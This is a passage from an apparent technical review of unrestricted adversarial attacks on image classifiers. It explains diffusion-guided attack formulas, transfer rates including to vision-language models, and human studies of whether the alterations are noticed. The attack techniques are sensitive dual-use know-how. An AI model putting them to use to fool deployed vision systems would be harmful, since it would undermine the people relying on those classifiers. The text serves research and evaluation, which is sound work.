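Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, defend this view. For a picture of class y, they define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered version x′ for which

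f(x′) ≠ y, but p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other class y′

where p is the true probability of each class. The condition on p rules out pictures whose class has really changed, such as a 5 redrawn as a 6.

Stutz and colleagues ran tests on letters from 1,000 fonts, using a known formula to rotate, shift, scale and slant them, so they could calculate the nearest point on the manifold to any picture. For pictures attacked with pixel noise, that point was almost always the original letter, which means the noise had pushed the picture almost straight off the manifold. Searching the formula's inputs instead produced adversarial examples on the manifold, though these were much harder to find. They conclude that robustness to adversarial examples on the manifold is essentially generalisation, and report that training on them improved accuracy on ordinary pictures.

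The manifold of real pictures is unknown, so a generative model has to approximate it. Poursaeed and colleagues found that training on their StyleGAN pictures slightly raised accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 88.9% to 89.5% for scenes and from 95.7% to 96.2% for faces. Training on pictures from Song and colleagues' attack lowered it by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on three datasets. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance of Song and colleagues' pictures from the manifold. This is plausible, but the classifiers and most of the data also differed, and Poursaeed and colleagues excluded from training any picture that needed more than ten steps to fool the network.

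Song and colleagues attribute their attack's success to *covariate shift*, a difference between the pictures a network learns from and those it later receives. This fits their human test, in which workers could usually tell the generated digits from real ones. Many of the network's mistakes on these pictures are therefore probably not generalisation errors in the strict sense.

The claim is true almost by definition for pictures that really are on the manifold, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Test accuracy measures how often a network fails on randomly drawn pictures, while an attacker searches for the rare failures. Wong and Kolter's classifier labelled 98.2% of ordinary test digits correctly, and the search still found 1,000 misclassified pictures for each of the ten digits. More training data may not remove such failures. Dunn and colleagues added 80,000 generated pictures to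 the training set in each round of their defence, and after 30 rounds the retrained generator still produced new failures, though an unknown share of these were the generator's errors rather than the classifier's.

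## What do diffusion models add to these attacks?

Many recent unrestricted attacks use diffusion models, which are more stable to train than GANs and usually produce better images. A GAN generates an image in one pass, whereas a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over tens or hundreds of steps. An attacker can intervene at any step, and the remaining steps tend to make the result look natural again.

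### From noise to a picture

To train the model, engineers add a known amount of noise to a picture x₀:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. The network learns to predict the noise from xₜ, often with the help of a class name or a caption. Its prediction, ε_θ, gives an estimate of the clean picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ) / √ᾱₜ

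Suppose ᾱₜ = 0.64, a pixel's value is 0.5 and its noise is 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimated clean value is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575.

A single estimate from heavy noise gives a poor picture. A common method called DDIM therefore puts back slightly less noise than before and repeats the process:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε_θ

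The early steps determine the image's layout, and the later steps fill in the details. Stable Diffusion, which most of the attacks below use, applies these steps to a compressed representation of the image and then decodes the result into a picture.

### Three places to intervene

Some attacks start from a real photograph and run DDIM backwards to turn it into a noisy code, from which the model can recover almost the same photograph. ACA, by Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues (2023), alters this code with gradient steps that raise a classifier's loss, then denoises it. DiffAttack, by Jianqi Chen and colleagues, also disrupts the model's links between the picture and its caption, while preserving the links between parts of the picture.

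*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a little noise in these codes can make the denoised picture look clearly different from the original. That fits the human study by Fazlija and colleagues, in which people noticed the changes made by ACA and DiffAttack.

An attacker can also leave the starting noise alone and steer each denoising step. AdvDiff, by Dai, Liang and Xiao (2024), moves the noisy picture in the direction

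−[ε_θ(xₜ) + ω · (ε_θ(xₜ, y) − ε_θ(xₜ))] / √(1 − ᾱₜ) + s · ∇ log p(ỹ | xₜ)

The first term, ε_θ(xₜ), is the noise the model predicts without being given the class, and removing it makes the picture more realistic. The difference ε_θ(xₜ, y) − ε_θ(xₜ) is the effect of giving the model the true class y, and ω, often 7.5, amplifies that effect so that the picture clearly shows y. The last term comes from the attacked classifier and raises its probability for a wrong class ỹ, with strength s. Adding gradients of log-probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the formula favours pictures that are realistic, show y and are classified as ỹ.

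*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) takes an ordinary denoising step, then adds the classifier's gradient, scaled to the noise at that step. The attack can also blend in a reference photograph, mostly in the regions that matter for recognising its true class. It makes three runs of up to 1,000 steps each, adjusting the starting noise towards the wrong class between runs.

A third approach changes the probability distribution from which the attack samples. AdvPP, by Andi Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives higher probability to images that both preserve the original's meaning and fool the classifier. Their later version replaces the single original image with a subject, such as one particular dog, which can appear in any pose or setting.

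### The hidden perturbation

Classifier guidance may not visibly change a generated picture. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) compared pictures generated with and without AdvDiff's guidance and found almost no difference. The guidance had added a faint pattern, much as an ordinary Lp attack on a generated picture would. Although AdvDiff sets no pixel limit, the changes in this comparison were in effect norm-bounded.

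Collins and colleagues suggest that this happens because ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples very close to most natural pictures. The diffusion model pulls the picture towards realism while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest point with the label ỹ, and a small hidden perturbation satisfies both.

A test with a simple defence supports this explanation. The defence averages a classifier's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of an image, which disrupts patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. It reduced the success rate of AdvDiff's guidance against ResNet-50 from 99.6% to 35.2% when the attack aimed for a random wrong class. PGD's success rate fell from 99.4% to 14.5%.

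### How NatADiff steers towards visible features

NatADiff, an attack by Collins and colleagues, is designed to imitate the mistakes that classifiers make on unaltered photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues collected such photographs in the ImageNet-A dataset, and many contain something typical of the wrong class. For example, a ResNet-50 labelled a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough, and its gradient for "snowplough" was strongest around the bus and the snow.

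To suppress hidden perturbations, NatADiff averages the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the estimated clean picture before it computes the gradient:

g = ∇ log σ_ỹ( (1/n) · Σᵢ h(Tᵢ(x̂₀)) )

T₁ to Tₙ are the transformations, h gives the classifier's scores and σ_ỹ turns them into a probability for ỹ. A pattern tied to exact pixel positions may fool the classifier in one copy but not in the next, so it has little effect on the average, while a visible feature of the wrong class affects the result in every copy. Using x̂₀ instead of xₜ also avoids giving noisy pictures to a classifier trained only on clean ones.

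Averaging alone did not lead to pictures like natural errors. NatADiff therefore also steers towards the overlap of the two classes, by replacing the bracket in AdvDiff's formula with

ε_θ(xₜ) + (1 − μ) · ω · v_y + μ · ρ · v_both

where v_y = ε_θ(xₜ, y) − ε_θ(xₜ) represents the pull of the true class, and v_both is the same difference for a prompt that names both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger". Collins and colleagues set ω = ρ = 7.5 and μ = 0.2, so the weights are 6 for "tiger" and 1.5 for the combined prompt. At some steps, NatADiff also adds noise back and denoises again, which gives the model a chance to repair damage from the guidance.

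The attack targets either a random wrong class or the wrong class whose name is closest in meaning to the true class. The table gives error rates for pictures made with gradients from ResNet-50. The second column gives the average error rate over eight other networks, two of them adversarially trained. FID compares a neural network's activations on two sets of pictures, and a lower value means the sets are more alike.

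| Attack | ResNet-50 | Eight other networks | FID to ImageNet-A | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs) | 5.3% | 5.7% | 94.7 | – |
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | – | 0.3 |
| NCF | 74.8% | 30.0% | 85.5 | 7 |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 76.8 | 14 |
| ACA | 78.8% | 49.6% | 77.9 | 97 |
| AdvDiff guidance, random class | 99.6% | 31.4% | 92.4 | 14 |
| AdvDiff guidance, similar class | 99.9% | 38.9% | 92.7 | 14 |
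| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 51.8% | 77.3 | 103 |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 64.3% | 95.9 | 103 |

NatADiff transfers best, but the attack may not have caused all of these errors. With AdvDiff's guidance towards a random class, the other networks' error rates stayed between 26% and 40%, whichever of three networks supplied the gradients. This suggests that even without an attack, classifiers give perhaps a quarter or a third of the generated pictures a label other than the intended one. The generator might produce the wrong object for a class name, for instance. Collins and colleagues do not report the error rate on unguided generated pictures, and the 5.7% in the table applies only to photographs.

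The comparison between versions of NatADiff is more reliable because they all use the same generator. For random classes, leaving out the averaging over transformations reduced transfer from 51.8% to 42.4%, while leaving out the steering towards both classes reduced it to 46.7%. The defence of averaging over copies reduced NatADiff's success on ResNet-50 only from 96.9% to 85.7%, partly because the attack had already averaged over similar transformations.

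The evidence that NatADiff reproduces natural errors is weaker. Its FID to ImageNet-A is low only when it targets a random class. The version that targets a similar class transfers best but scores 95.9, slightly worse than ordinary photographs at 94.7. DiffAttack, which makes small edits to ordinary photographs, scores 76.8, the lowest in the table. Collins and colleagues attribute this score to the photographs DiffAttack starts from, but those photographs score much worse before editing. A low FID to ImageNet-A may therefore partly reflect damage to the image rather than the features that cause natural mistakes.

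### Does the picture keep its true label?

Adding features of the wrong class can change what the picture shows. When Collins and colleagues raised μ from 0 to 0.5, transfer increased from 46.7% to 65.9%, and two common measures of image quality improved. But some pictures now showed objects from both classes, and in others the wrong class replaced the true one. The attack's success rate counts all of these pictures, even when the classifier correctly identifies what they now show.

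Collins and colleagues chose μ = 0.2 because they saw no such pictures at that setting. They then showed 22 people 60 pictures from 148 easily recognised classes and asked whether each contained the true class (91% of answers), the wrong class (7%) or neither (2%). Most pictures therefore kept their label, but the test was fairly easy, because it gave people the name of the true class and left out many classes that untrained people confuse. It also had no option for "both".

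The remaining 9% matter more for transfer than for success on ResNet-50, because a picture that really shows the wrong class is likely to get that label from every good classifier. If all of these pictures transferred, they would make up about 15% of NatADiff's transfers across its two versions combined.

In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) put the features of the wrong class into a separate object, the *carrier*. Their attack places the carrier in the background and then guides the whole picture towards the target class. They used 20 subjects, such as a particular dog or teapot, and 30 target classes.

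The carrier reduces the change to the subject because the attack scales its total change to a fixed size at each step. Suppose the classifier's gradient has length 3 over the subject and 4 over the rest of the picture. The total length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the subject receives 3/5 of the fixed step size. If a carrier adds a gradient of length 12 in its own region, the total becomes 13 and the subject's share falls to 3/13. In a test where every attack fooled ResNet-50, a neural network scored the subject's similarity to the original, with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.79 without a carrier and up to 0.98 with one.

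The transfer results depend heavily on what the carrier is. Without one, ResNet-50 returned the target class for 93% of the 600 pairs of subject and target, but other networks placed the target among their five most likely classes for only 2%. In one version of the attack, a carrier that resembled the target class raised this to 3%, while one that belonged to the target class raised it to 52%. Much of this transfer is probably correct recognition, since a network that lists "ambulance" among its five answers for a picture of a dog in front of an ambulance has recognised something that is there.

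Three people chose each picture's main subject from four labels, and the majority picked the original subject in 5,398 of 5,400 cases. This shows that the carrier stayed secondary, but the target class may still have been present. On ResNet-50, the guidance clearly did more than add an object. When the carrier belonged to the target class, the guidance brought that class into the top five predictions for 99.7% of the pictures where it had not been there before the attack.

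### Keeping the original photograph

APA, the attack by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, is based on *preference alignment*, the practice of tuning image generators towards pictures that people like. In APA, the attacker wants a picture that looks like the original and fools classifiers. Optimising a single score for both goals tends to sacrifice one for the other, so APA pursues them in turn. It first trains a small set of extra weights to make the generator reproduce the given photograph even when the photograph's code changes slightly. It then alters the code to fool a substitute classifier.

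During the second stage, APA also applies the classifier's gradient at each of the last ten denoising steps. It includes the intermediate estimates of the picture in the loss so that the attack does not depend too much on the substitute. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, APA fooled nine other networks on 88.0% of pictures on average, compared with 59.5% for ACA. Its pictures were also closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.23 compared with ACA's 0.37. A version that changes the model's internal representation of the caption instead of the code reached an LPIPS of 0.09, but its transfer rate fell to 62.1%.

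Computing a gradient through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory, because the program normally stores every intermediate code. ACA avoids this with an approximation that skips the denoising steps. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the steps reversible instead. It keeps two copies of the code and updates each using the other, in a way that it can undo exactly, so it can recalculate earlier codes when it needs them. This reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes and left the average success rate almost unchanged, at 67.3% compared with 67.1%.

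IDATA also divides the code into coarse and fine components and alters only the coarse ones. Pan and colleagues expected this to improve transfer because different networks rely on similar large structures. In their test, it instead lowered the average success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%, but it kept the images visually closer to the originals, reducing LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138.

### Attacks from a written instruction

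Some attacks start from a text prompt instead of a photograph. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, use prompts such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe". At each step, their attack, InSUR, finishes the denoising in up to four large jumps and takes the classifier's gradient from the rough picture this produces, which predicts the final picture better than a single estimate does. In one test, the jumps increased the average success rate from 43% to 60%.

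InSUR also generates an unattacked version of each picture and limits the distance between the two during denoising. Hu and colleagues count a success only if the classifier labels the unattacked version correctly, so the generator's failures don't inflate the success rate. With gradients from ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on an average of 62.0% of pictures across six networks, including ResNet-50.

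In a second test, the prompts also named a broader class, and confusing two members of that class, such as a great white shark and a tiger shark, no longer counted as a success. The success rate fell to 47.9%. A correction like this would probably also lower NatADiff's results for similar classes, since Collins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors the attack causes only confuse one dog breed with another.

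AdvDiff succeeded on 4.9% and 1.8% of pictures in the two tests by Hu and colleagues, but Collins and colleagues measured 99.6% for its guidance on ResNet-50. Stricter counting cannot explain the whole difference. The 4.9% is an average over six networks, so the rate on any one of them can be at most 29%. The two groups must therefore have implemented or configured the attack differently.

InSUR can also generate three-dimensional objects. ResNet-50 correctly recognised 2.8% of the attacked objects in videos of them rotating, but only 21.5% of the unattacked ones. In a small test of transfer to models that answer questions about pictures, attacks made with gradients from a CLIP model fooled LLaVA-1.5-7B on 22% of pictures and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 35%. Both are small, older models, and they had only four vehicle types to choose from.

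### Transfer to other and more robust networks

Unlike the query-based autoencoder attack of 2026, all of these attacks need gradients from a network the attacker can inspect, so they rely on transfer when the target is hidden. Computing time also limits them. NatADiff takes 103 seconds per picture on one high-end graphics card, or about 57 hours for the 2,000 pictures in each of its main experiments. InSUR takes about seven seconds per picture.

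The table compares each attack's success on the network that supplied the gradients with how well it transfers to other networks. The studies used different images and networks, so the rows can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Attack | Source of gradients | Success on that network | Other ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatADiff, similar class | ResNet-50 | 99% | 64% | 65% and 67% |
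| ScoreAdv | Inception-v3 | 93% | 50% | 48% and 58% |
| IDATA | Mixer-B | 96% | 57% | 57% to 66% |
| APA | ViT-B | 98% | 75% | 42% to 74% |

In every study, the attacks almost always fool the source network, so success there no longer distinguishes them. Transfer to other networks varies much more and depends on both the source network and the method. IDATA's average transfer rate ranged from 43% with gradients from Inception-v3 to 65% with gradients from Swin-B, a vision transformer.

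Most of the adversarially trained networks in these tests are older Inception or ResNet models, and they were about as vulnerable as ordinary ones. A more recent vision transformer, which Singh, Croce and Hein trained adversarially in 2023, was harder for APA to fool. APA succeeded on 42% of pictures, compared with 71% to 74% for three older adversarially trained networks. On the same transformer, ACA reached 51%, the hue and saturation shift of 2018 reached 39% and NCF reached 36%, so APA's large lead over simple recolouring almost disappeared. Part of its lead on other networks may come from fine patterns that good adversarial training teaches a network to resist.

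## Do people still see the right label, and do they notice the change?

When an attack has no pixel limit, only people can confirm that an altered picture still shows its original class. Researchers have asked people three different questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others:

| Question | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which class is this? | Whether the label survived | Whether people noticed the change |
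| Is this picture real or modified? | Whether the change shows when there is no original to compare | Whether the label survived |
| Which of these two pictures is altered, or are they the same? | Whether the change shows in a direct comparison | Whether the label survived, and whether anyone would notice without the original |

If a photograph of a dog were recoloured bright pink, people would still see a dog, but they would notice the change and wouldn't think the image looked real. If an attack turned a photograph of a lemon into a convincing photograph of an orange, people would call the result real, but the original label would no longer fit.

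The wording of the annotators' instructions also matters. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), five annotators voted on whether two pictures showed the "same item" and were told to answer "no" if one object looked excessively distorted. A "no" could therefore mean that an object looked too distorted, rather than that it had become something else.

### A large test of whether pictures look real

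SCOOTER, the study by Fazlija and colleagues, tested whether people notice the change, using 346 participants from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. They then rated pictures one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 pictures altered by a single attack, for a total of 34,600 ratings. Six further pictures were attention checks.

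The study covered six attacks, each with its own group of 50 to 74 participants. Three recolour a photograph (the hue and saturation shift, cAdv and NCF), and three use diffusion models (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA). All six targeted the same adversarially trained ResNet-50, and participants saw only altered pictures that had fooled it.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small or noisy study can't show that altered pictures look real just by finding no significant difference between their average ratings and those of real pictures. Such a study rarely finds a significant difference, even when the true averages differ. Suppose a few raters score real pictures 0.5 points higher than altered ones, with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the gap then runs from about −0.3 to 1.3. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the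 interval also includes gaps of more than a full point on the scale.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides how large a gap is still negligible, which for Fazlija and colleagues was 0.2 points. Let g be the average rating of real pictures minus the average rating of altered ones. Two one-sided tests then try to reject these two hypotheses:

g < −0.2

g > 0.2

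The pictures count as equivalent only if the data reject both. At the usual 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval for g must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. A study that finds a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05 has an interval from −0.03 to 0.13, so it passes. The noisy study above fails. If the standard error were 0.02, a gap of 0.05 would be statistically significant, but the study would still pass because the gap is negligible.

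Fazlija and colleagues chose the margin of 0.2 by simulation. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of their first three experiments, and the average rating of unaltered photographs differed from its usual value by up to 0.19. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings vary between groups of people, rather than a measured threshold for noticing a change.

### All six attacks failed

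The table gives each attack's success rate against the robust ResNet-50 and the average ratings:

| Attack | Success rate | Altered pictures | Real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

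AdvPP came closest to passing. Its pictures averaged −0.52, about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified", while real pictures averaged 0.59. The gap of 1.11 is more than five times the margin.

For all six attacks, the p-value in the test of g > 0.2 was almost exactly 1, so the reverse test, for evidence that the gap is larger than 0.2, would be highly significant. This matters because failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that people can tell the pictures apart.

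The most successful attack, NCF, also looked the most altered, and the least successful, AdvPP, looked the least altered. There were exceptions to this pattern. ACA fooled the network three times as often as the hue shift, yet the gap between its ratings for real and altered pictures was slightly smaller. This gap is a better measure of how altered the pictures looked than the ratings of altered pictures alone, because convincing alterations made people doubt real photographs too. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments rated real pictures lower than the other groups did, and they spent about eight seconds on each picture instead of six.

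The comparison between attacks is not entirely fair, because NCF's pictures came from about 2,700 successes and AdvPP's from only 241. An attack that succeeds only on the easiest pictures may need smaller changes. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* for comparing attacks at equal success rates. They studied pixel-noise attacks that have to transfer to other networks. At a fixed budget, the stronger attacks look worse. But when they varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at the same success rate, the stronger ones scored better on almost every measure of image quality. Those measures were all automatic, and no people rated the pictures.

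### Can automatic scores replace human judges?

Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the six attacks on eight automatic measures of image quality. On each measure, the best attack received five points and the worst none, so the maximum was 40. This ranking was nearly the reverse of the human one. NCF, which people found the most obviously altered, came first with 31 points. AdvPP and ACA, which had the smallest gaps in the human ratings, came second to last and last, with 17 and 11 points.

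This reversal may be partly due to the different numbers of pictures. One of the eight measures, a Fréchet distance similar to FID, tends to be too high when one set of pictures is small. It was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP, which had less than a tenth as many pictures.

A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing scores and ratings picture by picture. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures that compare an altered picture with its original, including LPIPS, and none followed the human ratings reliably across all six attacks. The best overall was TOPIQ, a quality score based on a neural network. Its rank correlation with the ratings (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.46 for the hue shift, 0.27 for DiffAttack, and at most 0.14 for the other four attacks.

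One likely reason is that the raters never saw the originals. ACA, for example, often produces a new picture that only loosely resembles the original photograph. Such a picture is far from the original on any of these measures, but it may still look like a real photograph. Automatic scores therefore can't show that people would not notice an attack, although they are the only evidence given for several of the attacks in earlier sections.

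### AI models as judges

A multimodal model can rate pictures on the same scale as people. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o nearly the same instructions as their participants and had it rate every picture separately. Rating 2,966 pictures would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a human study of one attack. GPT-4o gave real photographs an average of 1.81 and rated 96% of them as real. It rated the altered pictures as follows:

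| Attack | People's average | GPT-4o's average | Share GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |

GPT-4o did well on four attacks but missed most of AdvPP's pictures and more than a third of ACA's. It was therefore least reliable on the most convincing alterations, where researchers most need a good judge. It did better as a first screen for whole attacks. Its average ratings of real pictures and AdvPP's pictures differed by 1.31, far above the margin of 0.2, so it would have led researchers to reject all six attacks, as the human ratings did. A cheap screen like this can rule out a poor attack, but passing it would not show that the attack fools people.

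Newer models may react to changes that people do not notice. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models were asked to choose at random from a row of four roses, identical except that one had a blur too faint for people to notice casually. Claude 4.6 chose the blurred rose in 44 of 50 trials in English and all 50 in Chinese, GPT 5.1 spread its choices more widely, and two other models favoured an unblurred rose. The blurred rose was third in the row, so a habit of choosing the third position could explain part of the result. But if some models do react to blur this faint, they would be poor substitutes for people in tests of what people notice.

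Some researchers already have newer models rate images alongside people. In *To See is Not to Learn* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three human experts rated 60 image–text pairs with protective noise added to the images. The published scores are averages over all six raters, so they do not show whether the models agreed with the people. A fairer test would have newer models rate the SCOOTER pictures, since Fazlija and colleagues have published the human ratings for each one.

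### How far do the SCOOTER results reach?

SCOOTER participants never named the class, so their ratings don't show whether people still saw the right label. NCF's images could all have kept their original class despite their average rating of −1.69. The study refutes claims that these attacks are imperceptible, but it does not show that they fail to produce adversarial examples in the wider sense, which requires only that people still see the right label.

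The attacks may also have looked worse because they targeted a network trained to resist small pixel changes, which may take larger ones to fool. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that NCF and cAdv pictures look less altered in the papers that introduced them. To test whether their results depend on the target, they counted how many of four ordinary networks each picture also fooled. This count had almost no correlation with the human ratings (between −0.16 and 0.08). They take this as evidence that the results are not specific to one target. However, every picture came from an attack on the robust network, so the analysis can't show how visible the changes would be in an attack on an ordinary one.

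The participants were also unusually alert. They knew that some pictures were modified, had just seen examples of filters, recolouring and sharpened edges, and could earn a place on a leaderboard for correct answers. People who are not looking for alterations miss much more. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) divides detection into two steps: the edit attracts the viewer's attention, and the viewer then recognises it as wrong. It cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla inserted into the scans. A guard glancing at a monitor may be more like those radiologists than like a SCOOTER participant.

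Pixel noise can also be visible to people who are looking for it. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether 224-pixel-wide photographs of birds contained adversarial noise. They did poorly at 1/255, but recognised most of the altered pictures at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, and over 80% at 8/255. Four out of five pictures in the survey were altered, so a tendency to answer "altered" would have raised these rates. Still, the result suggests that keeping noise within the usual norm bound does not guarantee that people will miss it, and that studies of unrestricted attacks should include pixel noise for comparison.

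### Brief glances and forced choices

The label people give also depends on how long they look and which answers they can choose from. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut off further visual processing. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The pictures carried visible L∞ noise of 32/255. The researchers had designed this noise on ten networks to make a cat look like a dog or the reverse.

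Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same noise turned upside down, which was just as strong but hardly affected networks. People made more mistakes when the noise was the right way up. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane with noise designed to suggest a dog. They chose the class that the noise suggested more than half the time, so the noise affected what they saw and did not just obscure the picture.

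Elsayed and colleagues treat the label that people give without a time limit as the true one, and argue that their noise generally left it unchanged. Later evidence mostly supports this. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) repeated the cat and dog test with no time limit. People mislabelled 13.5% of pictures with the designed noise and 8.9% with the upside-down noise, so strong noise still caused a few extra errors.

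Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for much weaker effects. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph, such as an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. With noise of only 2/255, people chose the copy altered towards "cat" in 52% of trials, slightly but reliably more than chance. A neural network that had not been used to design the noise chose that copy in 85%. Yet people made few mistakes when naming the class of a single picture, even at 16/255. A forced comparison can thus detect an influence far too weak to change the label, so it is the wrong test for label preservation.

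Psychologists also disagree about how closely people's labels for adversarial images match a network's. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict the labels that machines give, even for pictures that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* counters that the agreement depends on which images and answers the researchers offer. People may choose an option only because its colour or another superficial feature fits best. Agreement fell almost to chance in experiments that controlled for such factors. The same problem can affect checks of label preservation. If the only options are "tiger" and "toilet paper", people may choose "tiger" for a picture they would otherwise have called a leopard.

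### How the 2021 competition scored its entries

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe a contest that combined automatic and human scores. Contestants altered 5,000 photographs in each of three stages, without access to the target networks. A computer scored the first two stages:

score = 100 × success rate × √(1 − FID/200) × √(1 − 2(L − 0.2))

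Here L is the LPIPS distance between the altered and original pictures. The formula clips L to the range 0.2 to 0.7 and caps FID at 200. For example, an entry with 80% success, an FID of 50 and an L of 0.3 scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.87 × 0.89, or about 62. The LPIPS term discouraged contestants from submitting unrelated internet pictures that classifiers are known to get wrong.

In the final stage, five annotators compared each successful picture with its original. A majority vote decided whether the meaning had survived, which gave a label score of 1 or 0. The annotators also rated the picture's quality in five levels. The final score was the sum, over all successful pictures, of

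label score × average quality / 5

The published scale runs from 1 (best quality) to 5 (worst), so using it directly in the formula would reward low-quality images. The organisers presumably reversed the scale, since they treat a higher average as better.

The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000. Its successful pictures averaged 2.85 out of 5, with those that had lost their meaning counted as zero. This average does not show how often the pictures kept their labels. All of them might have done so with an average quality of 2.85, or 71% might have done so with an average quality of 4. The annotators also saw the original while judging the meaning, so they knew what to look for and were probably more lenient.

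Although the contest was for unrestricted attacks, the winning team used an L∞ attack. The team tried budgets from 4/255 to 64/255 and used the smallest that fooled a separate group of networks. The fourth- and fifth-place teams also used L∞ noise, with fixed limits of 32/255 and 16/255. This makes sense under the final scoring rule, because visible noise may lower a picture's quality score but seldom changes what it shows.

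*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), the winners' paper, includes a version of the attack that does not limit pixel changes. Fazlija and colleagues tested this version in a seventh experiment with 50 people. The gap between real and altered pictures was 1.01, slightly smaller than AdvPP's but about five times the margin. The attack had no access to the robust ResNet-50 and fooled it on only 3.6% of pictures.

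### What a sound validation should report

Researchers should count an attack as successful only after checking that people still see the original class. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 900 of 1,000 pictures, and people confirm the original class in 720 of those 900. The success rate is then 72%, not 90%. Estimating the share of confirmed labels from a sample that includes failed attacks can overstate it, because a picture that has lost its original label is more likely to "fool" a good classifier.

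For the label check, raters should:

- name the class without seeing the original or knowing the intended answer;
- have as much time as they want;
- choose from options that include similar classes, "more than one" and "none of these";
- label some unaltered pictures too, because people also make mistakes on those, especially with classes such as dog breeds.

A claim that people can't see the change needs a separate test, preferably with different raters. The report should give the gap between real and altered pictures with a confidence interval, and compare it with a margin the researchers fixed in advance. It should also state whether the raters saw the originals, how long they looked, what they knew about the alterations, and how many people the researchers excluded and why.

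Papers should report both results alongside the attack's success rate, at several attack strengths and for both an ordinary and a robust target. Otherwise, an attack can look good because it rarely works. Some attacks, such as a spammer's, only need to pass the label check, but an attack must pass both checks to support a claim that nobody would notice the change.

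## Can a learned measure of visual similarity set the limit instead?

People can't check every picture that an attack tries or that adversarial training produces, so a computer has to determine which changes count as small. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi set a fixed limit on the distance from each original picture and measure that distance with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to two pictures. Their *neural perceptual threat model* is meant to cover every change that people would not notice, whether noise, a warp or a new colour. It leaves out visible changes that keep the class, such as a printed patch stuck onto the scene.

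### How LPIPS compares two pictures

LPIPS comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Both pictures pass through a trained image network such as AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. The distance is

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l 1/(H_l · W_l) · Σ_{h,w} ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ_l,hw − ŷ₀_l,hw) ‖²

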